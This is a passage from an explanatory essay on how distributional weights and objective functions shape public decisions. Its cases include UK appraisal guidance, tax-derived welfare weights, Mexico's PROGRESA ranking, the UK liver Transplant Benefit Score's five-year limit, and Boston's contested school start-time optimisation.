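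The UK leaves more to judgement. *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes how costs and benefits fall on different groups and places. It does not allow analysts to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. Analysts can describe small distributional effects in words, but they should measure significant ones group by group. If redistribution is an aim of the proposal, or its distributional effects are very large, they should also estimate the effects on each group's welfare.

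The Green Book already applies the principle behind income weights to people living at different times. Its standard discount rate makes future benefits count for less, partly because future people are likely to be richer and an extra pound will do less for them. The guidance removes this part of the rate for effects on health and life, since an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. So analysts routinely give less weight to a pound that goes to richer people in the future, but they usually have to make a special case for giving less weight to a pound that goes to richer people today.

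Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the 2026 Green Book for encouraging distributional weighting more strongly where it is relevant, while London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says the new edition's analytical foundations are consistent with those of earlier editions. Weights are rarely used in practice. Researchers found five UK analyses from 2016 to 2020 that used them, mostly of policies that moved income between rich and poor, and none from the United States or the European Union.

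The person who first receives a benefit may not keep it, which makes weights harder to apply. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass from one market into others. Suppose a faster train saves tenants on half the median income £100 each, and their landlords, who have twice the median income, then raise the rent by £100. At η = 1.4, the saving is worth £264 if the tenants keep it and £38 if it ends up with the landlords. An objective function that counts only the initial saving to passengers would use the £264 figure even after the rent rise.

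The Green Book also asks analysts to report switching values, the values at which an assumption would stop an option from being value for money. If analysts did this for η, they could tell a minister that the road is worth building only if η is below 0.66. People who disagree about the right weight could then still agree on which weights would change the decision.

### Reading weights from a tax system

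Instead of choosing weights, analysts can assume that existing policy is the best possible under some set of weights and work out what the weights must be. Economists call the results inverse-optimum weights. The Saez formula that the AI Economist competed against turns a social weight into a tax rate, so running it backwards turns a tax rate into a social weight:

G = 1 − a × e × rate/(1 − rate)

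The letters mean the same as before, and G is measured relative to an average weight of 1. With a tax rate of 40%, an income spread (a) of 2 and an elasticity (e) of 0.25, G is 0.67 for people above the given income. The tax rate is then consistent with valuing an extra dollar for these people at two thirds of a dollar spread over the whole population.

In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren applied this approach to US tax returns from 2012. He found that a dollar of benefit to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. Unlike income weights, his weights are based on the cost of moving money between rich and poor through taxes, which change how much people work and how much income they report. Because of that cost, the government could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by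 making taxes less progressive, and Hendren used this ratio as the weight.

Hendren's weights correct the Kaldor–Hicks test so that it measures whether the winners could compensate the losers through existing taxes. If each dollar of the bus users' $200,000 loss counts 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar of the drivers' gain, the weighted loss is $300,000 to $400,000, which is still less than the drivers' $500,000 gain. The road passes the test because the drivers could compensate the bus users even after allowing for the side effects of taxation. It failed under OMB's weights, which counted a dollar seven times as much for the bus users as for the drivers. The results differ because Hendren's weights measure what compensation would cost, while OMB's measure how much the loss hurts the bus users if they are not compensated.

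Inverse-optimum weights reflect whatever produced the tax rates, so they may differ from society's values. Suppose high earners lobby successfully for a cut in their rate from 40% to 30%. With a and e unchanged, G rises from 0.67 to 0.79, even though nobody's view of fairness has changed. A designer who copied the new weight into an automated system would carry the effect of that lobbying into every decision the system makes.

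The weights also reflect legislators' mistakes. If e is really 0.8, the 40% rate implies a G of about −0.07, which would mean the government considered extra money for high earners slightly harmful in itself. A simpler explanation is that legislators underestimated how people would respond to the tax, but the formula gives the same G either way.

### What a Mexican programme's ranking implies

Tax systems reveal only how a government treats people with different incomes. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the method to any programme that ranks people by several characteristics. A family may rank high because the programme would help it more or because officials care more about it, and the ranking alone cannot show which. If two families are tied, and the programme would raise consumption by 20% in the first and 10% in the second, the tie implies that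 the first family has half the weight of the second.

They studied PROGRESA, a programme of cash payments to poor Mexican households that began in 1997. They write the value of including a household as

w × (b₁ × effect on consumption + b₂ × effect on sick days + b₃ × effect on missed school + a)

The weight w depends on the household's characteristics, each b is the value placed on one outcome, and a is the value of making the payment regardless of its measured effects. Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how the effects varied between households. They could do this because the government had randomly assigned 320 villages to start in 1998 and another 186 to wait until 2000. They then used a logistic model, like the one RLHF developers fit to comparisons, to find the weights and values that made the programme's actual ranking of 7,767 households most probable.

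To separate weights from effects, the method needs something that changes how much a household benefits without changing how much officials care about that household. Björkegren and colleagues assume that fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, meet this condition. If officials did care about these details, the estimates would mix weights and effects.

The table converts their estimates into a household's weight relative to that of an otherwise similar household, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

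| Household | 1999 ranking | 2003 ranking | Residents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 (0.80–0.96) | 1.06 (1.01–1.22) | 1.07 (1.06–1.07) |
| Twice the income | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.95 (0.83–1.09) |
| One more member | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) | 1.09 (1.08–1.10) | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 (0.39–0.61) | 0.66 (0.56–0.74) | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) |

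PROGRESA's 1999 ranking implies a slightly lower weight on indigenous households than on otherwise similar ones, even though it placed indigenous households well above them. Indigenous households' consumption rose so much more that equal weights would have placed them higher still. If the programme's only goal had been to raise school attendance, it would have given priority to richer households, because their children's attendance improved more.

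The weights on income look small next to OMB's, but they add to a preference for poorer households that is already in the measure of consumption. Björkegren and colleagues count consumption in logarithms, so an extra peso is worth twice as much to a household that consumes half as much. If consumption is proportional to income, the logarithm and the 1999 weight together correspond to an η of about 1.2 for gains in consumption.

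The finding about indigenous households depends on this use of logarithms. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in plain pesos instead, the implied weight on them became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking alone suggests. An auditor therefore faces the problem of comparing people's utilities again, and must decide how much a peso is worth to each household before saying whom a programme favours.

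Probably no one held the values in the table, either. The programme's analysts classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score that approximated this classification from characteristics such as language, housing and occupation. Households whose head had finished middle school received about half the weight of others, most likely because education predicts income, not because an official thought that educated parents' children mattered less. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe the weights as consistent with the policy and do not claim that anyone chose the policy because of them.

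Inferred weights can mislead in other ways too. If officials are racially biased and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the bias may appear as a preference about income. If officials misjudged who would benefit, their mistake shows up in the weights as a value. If they cared about a kind of need that the survey did not record, the weights may wrongly suggest that they cared about whichever recorded outcome is correlated with it. The data cover only households in poor villages with both a young child and a school-age child.

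For these reasons, inferred weights are more useful for auditing a policy than for writing the next one. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that a local organisation could work out the weights behind a proposed vaccine allocation and present them at a public hearing. Officials would then have to defend the weights or change them. A designer who trained a new system to imitate past allocations would carry over their weights without anyone having to defend them.

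### Asking the public

Surveys can supply weights that do not depend on past policy. Björkegren and colleagues asked Mexican residents to choose between households, varying the amounts until each respondent was indifferent. They also asked how much society should value effects on children, compared with how much parents would. They conclude that residents' values were broadly similar to the programme's, except that residents favoured indigenous households. The gap on education is wider than that summary suggests, since the programme cut the weight on educated households by about half, while the median resident cut it by 6%. Residents also valued children's health much more than the programme's ranking implied.

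The narrow interval for indigenous households, 1.06 to 1.07, shows how precisely the survey estimated the median answer, not how closely Mexicans agree. A median of 1.07 could come from a population in which almost everyone answers 1.07, or from one in which nearly half would give indigenous households no extra weight and nearly half would double it. To know how many people would object to a weight, a designer needs the whole distribution of answers.

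Results can also change from one survey to the next. In Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), an earlier version of the research, 315 residents answered similar questions in 2021. Their implied weight on an indigenous household was 0.94, below that of other households, with an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.07. Their weight on a household with twice the income was 0.87, compared with 0.95 two years later. The intervals are wide enough that both surveys could reflect the same opinions, but a system built on the 2021 survey would have slightly disfavored indigenous households, while one built on the later survey would have slightly favored them.

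Public bodies also consult the people affected in other ways. Boston surveyed parents about school start times, and organ allocators asked patients about livers. A single average or median of the responses hides minority views, as a pooled reward model does.

### Letting people's models vote

WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, keeps people's views separate for longer. It concerned 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation receives each donation. A short trip is easier for the volunteer driver, but the nearest organisation may not be in the area with the greatest need.

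Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a model of their own priorities. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, size and the time since the last donation, and a program fitted a model to their choices. They could also write their own scoring rule, then pick whichever model represented them better. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. A human dispatcher sees the highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

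The participants disagreed about how much need should count relative to distance, and about how many votes each group should have. On average, they gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. These shares are distributional weights on opinions, and they give staff more power than 46% suggests. If two organisations are competing for a donation and each group votes as a block, staff lose only when all three other groups oppose them. The recipient organisations, which lose most from a bad allocation, therefore need the support of both volunteers and donors to outvote staff.

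Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations and found that it sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's dispatchers had, without making trips longer. Participants could also see what their own model did and correct it, which is not possible with a median. But the Borda count uses only rankings, so a pantry that would run out of food gets no more help from the vote than one that only wants extra stock, unless the other participants' models already give weight to need.

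### Preferences that economists leave out

Economists who write welfare functions usually do not ask any of these people. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski criticises the common assumptions that people have the same preferences, care only about consequences and care only about themselves. He admits that he has used welfare functions in his own research partly because they are easy to analyse, and worries that such functions are often remote from what people want. In an earlier version of the paper, he adds that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour.

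Experiments have repeatedly shown that many people care about how others fare. Manski proposes counting this concern in each person's utility, with one part for their own circumstances and another for the distribution, before adding up the utilities. This can change the utilitarian choice without giving extra weight to the worse-off. In the ministry's case, option 2 leads option 3 by 700 points in total, but the worst-off group scores 14 points higher under option 3. If each of the 100 people gains more than half a point of utility for every extra point the worst-off group receives, option 3 has the higher total. If only 40 people care, each must gain more than 1.25 points.

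These preferences are hard to detect in ordinary behaviour. Manski shows that people behave exactly as if they were selfish when their own choices have a negligible effect on everyone else and their concern for others is separable from their concern for themselves. Someone who would vote for much higher taxes may still take the best-paid job available and claim every deduction, because their own choice would not noticeably change the distribution. An objective learned from people's work and spending would therefore give no weight to equality, even if they care about it. Surveys and votes on policy are more likely to reveal such preferences.

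People also mean different things by equality. In Manski's example, a treatment cures some groups more often than others, so a health service can equalise the rates at which groups receive it or the rates at which they recover, but not both. Equality between groups is also compatible with any amount of inequality within them. Two ethnic groups could have identical distributions of opportunity while some members of each had almost none. A designer can learn very little from a survey that asks whether people support "equity" unless it specifies which kind.

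The main argument against Manski's proposal is that some people's feelings about others are hostile. He acknowledges that people may want to increase some inequalities or discriminate against particular groups. If the sixty members of group A felt better whenever group C lost out, a utilitarian sum that included their feelings would count C's losses partly as benefits. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who explains that normative economics usually leaves out altruism and jealousy so that what people receive does not depend on how much others like them. A designer could include sympathy and exclude spite, but somebody would then have to decide which preferences count, and the welfare function would again contain a judgement that did not come from the public.

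## Allocating donor organs

Nobody can compensate a patient who dies because a donated liver went to someone else, whereas a government can, at least in principle, compensate people who lose from a road or a tax. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its 2024/25 annual report. Since March 2018 it has used a formula to decide which patient gets the first offer of many donated livers. It compared several goals before choosing one, and patients and doctors have since argued about whom that choice harms.

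### Three goals for one liver

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals that the NHS considered. Need gives priority to the patient who is likely to die soonest without a transplant. Utility gives priority to the patient likely to live longest after one. Benefit gives priority to the patient who gains the most extra life, meaning expected survival with a transplant minus expected survival without one. A different patient can come first under each goal, as in this invented example.

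| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Extra life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 month | 6 years | 5.9 years |
| Beth | 5 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Carl | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years |

Need selects Amir, utility selects Beth and benefit selects Carl.

Most countries allocate livers by need. This rule is easy to understand, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards, so the same number of livers may produce fewer years of life. Allocating by utility gives the most years of life after surgery per organ, but it gives livers to people like Beth who could have waited, and doctors find survival after a transplant hard to predict. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two. It can still pass over the sickest patient, and it depends on predictions of survival both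 with and without a transplant, so an error in either affects the result. It counts an extra day of life the same whoever receives it, so it is the utilitarian rule applied to days of life.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service made its choice. Before 2018, each liver went to a transplant centre according to geographic zones, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. The researchers used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated which patients in a separate group would have received a liver if allocation were based on need (the first model), utility (the second) or benefit (a combination of the two). They compared deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and judged the combination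 best.

According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, UK policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list, not from the day of the transplant. A scheme judged only on survival after surgery could improve its results by choosing healthier patients, because the measure would leave out deaths on the waiting list. But total deaths on the list and total years of life could not show whether one age group had gained at the expense of another.

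### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The formula is called the Transplant Benefit Score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. For each patient it estimates

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it

A patient's expected number of days of survival is the sum of the chances of being alive on each day. If a patient has a 90% chance of being alive on a particular day with the transplant and a 40% chance without it, that day adds half a day to the score. A patient's score varies by donor because the donor's characteristics affect survival. The highest-scoring patient gets the offer, which their doctors can decline.

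The score is used for only some donated livers. About half of donated livers come from people whose hearts have stopped, and these go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The national scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, but a few patients, including those whose liver has suddenly failed, are on separate high-priority lists. According to Allen and colleagues, the score was used to allocate 68% of the livers from these donors in the scheme's first two years.

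Some people need a transplant for unusual conditions, known as variant syndromes, that the score does not cover. The scheme therefore sends this group a random tenth of the livers that reach the non-urgent stage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) counts 491 such livers out of 4,910. The scheme ranks patients in this group by waiting time, which does not affect priority for anyone else.

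### What the five-year limit leaves out

Seven patient groups object to the score's five-year limit in a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The groups say the designers chose this limit because they lacked longer-term data, and argue that it underestimates how much younger people benefit. The submission cites a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, who applied the score to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh and filled in the remaining details with synthetic data. The table shows the median predictions in days.

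| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The median scores were 1,317 for the older patients and 706 for the younger ones. These differ slightly from the last row of the table because subtracting two medians does not give the median of the differences. By either measure, the older patients score almost twice as high. Of the 624-day gap in the table, 598 days come from survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival with one.

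The five-year limit means that no patient can get credit for more than 1,826 days. A 30-year-old who would live for decades with a new liver therefore gets nearly the same credit as a 65-year-old who would live for ten years. No improvement in younger patients' survival after surgery could close the gap, because even guaranteed survival for all five years would raise the younger patient's score only to 1,826 − 861 = 965, well below 1,336.

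Suppose an older patient would live 15 years with a transplant and 9 months without one, while a younger patient would live 30 years with a transplant and 27 months without one.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.25 years | 2.75 years | Older |
| 10 | 9.25 years | 7.75 years | Older |
| 20 | 14.25 years | 17.75 years | Younger |
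| No limit | 14.25 years | 27.75 years | Younger |

The order changes when the limit reaches 16.5 years. Doubling the limit from five years to ten makes no difference in this example because both recipients would be alive throughout the added years. In practice, some older recipients would die between the fifth and tenth years, so raising the limit would start to help younger patients at a lower limit than the example suggests.

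The limit acts as a distributional weight that gives full value to each day in the first five years and none to any later day. A designer could instead discount later years gradually. In the example, the older patient would then come first only if the discount were about 11% a year or more, which is a high rate for human life. The lack of data was a good reason to be cautious about later years, but valuing them at zero is also an estimate, and surely too low for a 30-year-old.

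*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* suggests what counting survival over a longer period might show. Transplants added 4.93 years of life for people aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or more. The older group's large advantage disappears, but the youngest adults do not gain the most. These figures also stop at a cut-off. They compare people who received a transplant with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

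There is also an ethical argument for a short limit. Counting whole lifetimes would push many people in their late sixties down the list because of their age, and some people think everyone's next few years deserve equal weight. But the five-year score gives older patients priority, because they are expected to die sooner without a transplant.

### Errors that a longer count would not fix

The time limit would favour older patients even if every prediction were perfect. Attia and colleagues also doubt the predictions, particularly those about survival without a transplant. Statisticians base these on waiting-list records, which patients leave when they receive a liver. Before 2018, doctors in each centre chose patients by need. If they were especially quick to transplant younger patients whose health was failing, the younger patients who remained in the records would be healthier on average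 than younger patients as a whole. The score would then overestimate how long younger patients can survive without a transplant.

Prediction error would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, with the younger group's true survival without a transplant being about 237 days rather than the predicted 861. But there is some reason to suspect the predictions. Both age groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the UK's scale for the severity of liver disease, and were also equally ill on two scales used abroad. Yet the score predicted that the younger group would survive more than three times as long without a transplant. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The severity scales are not conclusive, because they leave out age, and an older person may be more likely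 to die than a younger one with the same test results.

The two faults need different fixes. Better data would correct the 861 if it is wrong, but the calculation would still leave out days after the fifth year. Extending the limit would include those days without removing any bias in the waiting-list records.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the predictions in October 2022. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the data had shown a statistically significant effect. Software faults can matter too. In September 2019, an untested change introduced with new kidney and pancreas schemes altered the number of patients appearing on the liver program's lists. The service removed the change eight days later.

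### Fewer deaths on the list

The strongest defence of the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, as Allen and colleagues found. They also found that survival after a transplant did not get worse, and that survival measured from the day of joining the list improved. The allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the list became roughly equal across ages.

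Whether that shift was fair depends on what should be equal. A policymaker can count it as a success if the goal is for everyone on the list to face the same risk of death, but not if the goal is for equally ill patients to have equal priority, because the younger patients were just as ill on the standard scales. A prioritarian who considers whole lifetimes would give the younger patient extra weight even if both stood to gain the same number of days, because someone who dies at 35 has lived half as many years as someone who dies at 70.

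The fall in deaths also has more than one possible cause. The 2018 reform changed the goal from need to benefit and replaced regional allocation with a single national list. A national list could save lives under any of the three goals, because a very sick patient no longer has to wait for a local donor. The pre-launch simulations are better evidence about the choice of goal because they compared the models on the same patients, but any errors in the models' predictions would also affect the simulations.

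More recent results are mixed. In the comparison years before the scheme, 10–11% of adults on the non-urgent list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. The *Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, puts the figure at 6–12%, depending on the year they joined. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12–14% before the scheme and 9–14% after. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted the scheme during this period, and the figures include patients who received livers outside it, so they reflect the whole system and not just the score.

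### The review and the patients who wait longest

People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, are usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. *NLOS* (2025), the charity PSC Support's statement on a draft of the official review of the scheme, says that these patients wait longer than others and that the review links this to the weight on age. A longer time limit would meet only part of their complaint, because the score counts days of life regardless of their quality. In the joint submission, one person who waited more than three years describes being too ill to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. Another had itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible.

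Designers could include these burdens by giving less value to a day lived with severe symptoms. If each day that the median younger patient spends without a transplant counted as half a day, the 861 days would become about 430. The score would rise from 712 to roughly 1,140, which is still below the older group's 1,336. However, both the review and PSC Support accept that doctors lack well-tested tools for measuring quality of life in these patients.

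According to PSC Support, the draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical facts beyond UKELD. It also recommended that the score not use age as an unadjusted variable. The change to how age is used may matter more to younger patients than the move to need. If need meant predicted survival without a transplant, the older patients would still come first, because their predicted survival is 263 days, compared with 861 for the younger patients. The two groups would tie at 56 if need meant UKELD alone. Officials who have agreed to put need first still have to decide how to measure it.

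The draft also proposed bringing cancer patients and people with variant syndromes into the same system, with extra points for certain diagnoses. These points would be distributional weights that everyone could see and dispute. Patients would also be able to appeal against their priority and check their score with a calculator. PSC Support wants both measures, since patients cannot easily challenge a score they can't see or understand.

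In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. The service's medical director then announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation, but he gave no date for a new formula. PSC Support had already complained that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years. Until a new system has proved fair, it wants individual centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because this gives doctors some scope to help PSC patients who miss out under the national score.

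### Children and adult donor hearts

Hearts are allocated differently. Patients are grouped into tiers by urgency, and each heart is offered to the tiers in a fixed order until a centre accepts it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) describes the old order, in which most hearts from donors aged 16 or over went first to adults in the super-urgent and urgent tiers, and only then to children and small adults in the same tiers. Clinicians at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, asked for a review.

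The working group reported that 19% of children listed as urgent between 2018 and 2023 died within a year, compared with 12% of adults. Rushton (2025), whose analysis informed the group, found that more than 80% of patients of every age survived the first year after a transplant. On these averages, children have the greater need and probably also benefit more over one year. But the children at greatest risk were the youngest and smallest, who are least able to use an adult's heart. The group responded that giving older children more adult hearts would leave more small hearts for younger children.

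The group considered several new sequences for allocating hearts. Ranking adults and children together by waiting time would largely end regional allocation in the top tiers, so hearts would travel further and might work less well in adult recipients. Another option was easy to introduce but would have placed urgent children above super-urgent adults, which the group thought unfair. The group also suggested that the public might want children to come first where the law allows, but cited no survey.

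On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children higher priority for heart transplants from the following week. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), suitable adult hearts will go to urgent children ahead of adults, and the service expects heart transplants in children to rise by a third. Urgent children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults. It is unclear from the article whether children will also come before super-urgent adults.

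Unless the number of usable hearts rises, each extra heart for a child leaves one fewer for an adult. The adults most likely to wait longer are those on the urgent list who need a heart of a size that would also suit an older child. Because far more adults than children receive hearts, the loss to adults will look small as a percentage. If transplants rose from 30 to 40 a year in children and fell from 170 to 160 in adults, for example, that would be a rise of a third for children and a fall of only 6% for adults, although ten more adults would go without a heart that year.

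## Setting school start times

Convenient school start times are scarce because buses are expensive. A bus usually carries pupils for one school at a time, but after dropping them off it can collect pupils for a school that starts later. Suppose a city has nine schools that need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the city needs 90 buses. If three start at 7:30, three at 8:30 and three at 9:30, the same 30 buses can serve all nine. But if most families want to start around 8:30, the six schools that start earlier or later have a time their families like less.

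Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to assign start times, with help from some of the same researchers. Boston approved its plan in December 2017 and suspended it about two weeks later. San Francisco introduced a new timetable at all 133 of its public schools in 2021.

### What Boston asked the program to optimise

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the problems with Boston's school start times, which had hardly changed since 1990. About 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., although research links early starts to depression, lower achievement and car accidents among teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4 p.m. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, while high school students from poor families were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Transport took more than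 a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

The three researchers, then at MIT, won a contest the district held in 2017. Their program first planned new bus routes for the existing start times. These routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 when staff planned them by hand. The program could cut this to 450 if it also chose the start times, which it did by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, one for each goal, with weights the district chose.

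Some terms in the objective depend on one school's start time, such as a penalty for a high school that starts before 8. Bus costs depend on pairs of schools, because one bus can serve both only if the gap between their start times leaves room for the second trip. There are far too many combinations of start times to check them all, so the program begins with any timetable and finds the best times for a few schools while holding the others fixed. It repeats this with different schools until it finds no further improvement.

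After consulting the public, the district chose four main goals. It wanted more high school students to start after 8 a.m., fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4 p.m., better times for schools with many special education pupils, and lower bus costs so that it could spend the savings in classrooms. It also wanted to share the benefits equitably.

The elementary goal penalises late finishes but not early starts. Moving a school from 9:30 to 7:15 earns the same credit as moving it to 8:30, because both changes end the school day by 4 p.m., even though the 7:15 start sends young children home soon after 1 p.m. The high school goal adds to the pressure for early starts, because other schools have to use the early buses that high schools give up. Bertsimas and colleagues found that Boston could make large improvements on both goals at little or no cost, but this includes only the costs that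 the program counted.

### How families' preferences dropped out

*Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a Boston Public Schools presentation to the city's school committee, reported the preferences of 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who responded to a survey. Each person rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite scored 0. They averaged these scores for each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff, and then averaged across schools, weighted by enrolment. Rescaling corrects for people who rate everything high or everything low, but it also removes differences in how much is at stake. If 7:15 is the least favourite time of two parents, it scores 0 for both, even if one would lose their job and the other would be mildly annoyed.

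The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but parents disagreed even within schools. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Raising the average score by one point could require dozens more buses. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise the average and turned to its broader goals. Its presentation quoted a parent who suggested that officials "take the parental preference piece largely off the table".

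The district had good reasons not to rely on the average. It would have hidden the families who strongly disliked their new time, and schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. The survey also couldn't show whether parents' work schedules led poorer families to want different times for their younger children. But once the district dropped the score, the objective took little account of a family's inconvenience unless it involved one of the four goals.

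### The planned timetable

Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* reports that officials expected the plan to raise the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%, and to cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. To achieve this, the plan would change start times at 84% of the city's 125 schools.

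Estimates of the savings varied. Bertsimas and colleagues put them at up to $18 million. The law professor Ellen Goodman estimates up to $15 million in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review. At a public meeting, officials cited $5–10 million for the new routes and times together. The range matters because the savings were part of what the district offered families in return for the disruption.

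The district also checked how the plan would affect different racial groups. According to Goodman, 39% of white students already started between 8 and 9 a.m., and white students were the only group for whom this was the most common slot. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would start then. By this measure, the plan improved every group's position and almost eliminated the differences between groups.

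The local branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and two other groups disagreed. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* says that the plan would give more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, unpopular start times before 8 or after 9 a.m. Both sets of figures could be right, because Goodman's cover students of all ages. Suppose half the students in a group are in elementary school, and 30% of those start between 8 and 9. If 78% of the older students also start then, the figure for the whole group is 54%. The average across ages can improve even if younger children lose these start times to teenagers. *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, by the parents' group QUEST, says that families of every race would lose 8 to 9 a.m. starts. This is consistent with Goodman's figures only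 if it refers to younger pupils.

The civil rights groups also rejected the measure itself. They argued that parents of color were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same start time could do them more harm. Giving the same proportion of each group a popular start time assumes that an unpopular one harms every family equally.

### Who lost

Start times at seventeen elementary schools would have shifted by two hours or more, in some cases from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. The Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* describes a single mother, Jovani Fox, whose five-year-old attended one of these schools. Her daughter would have had to wake at 5 a.m. and would have finished school at 1:15 p.m. Fox already paid for care before and after school, and would have needed afternoon care until 6 p.m.

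One Boston provider charged more than $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m., a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. At the same hourly rate, care starting at 1:15 p.m. would cost about $1,290, or around 60% of that family's income.

Even schools the plan was meant to help could end up worse off. At the Henderson, a school for all ages where about 42% of the 852 students had special needs, the plan would have moved the start from 8:30 to 7:15. Officials thought an earlier start would help because the early buses were more reliable. Parents said it would seriously harm the students who depended on the school. The district had included special education in its goals, but it disagreed with these families about which start times were better.

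Opposition grew quickly. About 200 people attended a school committee meeting, nearly 9,000 signed a petition, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. The district held ten more public meetings and suspended the new times before Christmas. By January it had agreed to a one-year moratorium. It kept the new bus routes, which had already let it remove 50 buses and save up to $5 million a year.

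### A missing term for disruption

One well-supported explanation for the failure is that the objective left out childcare and how much each family's start time would change. Before the vote, the district's own presentation listed the need for more care before and after school as one of the themes from its public meetings. The program could also have limited disruption. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for departing from current times among the options they explored with the district, and Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that officials considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but gave priority to other goals.

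Including that goal might not have protected the families who lost most, because its effect depends on how the program measures change. Suppose two timetables need the same number of buses, and all schools are the same size. Timetable P moves ten schools by 30 minutes each, while timetable Q moves two schools by 2 hours and 15 minutes each.

| What the program minimises | Timetable P | Timetable Q | Choice |
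|---|---|---|---|
| Number of schools that move | 10 | 2 | Q |
| Total minutes of change | 300 | 270 | Q |
| Sum of squared minutes | 9,000 | 36,450 | P |
| Largest change at one school | 30 | 135 | P |

If the objective penalized overall change, measured by the number of schools affected or the total minutes, the program would select Q, which concentrates the disruption on two schools. Squaring the minutes gives more weight to large changes, much as a prioritarian rule gives more weight to the badly off. The program could have used any of these measures.

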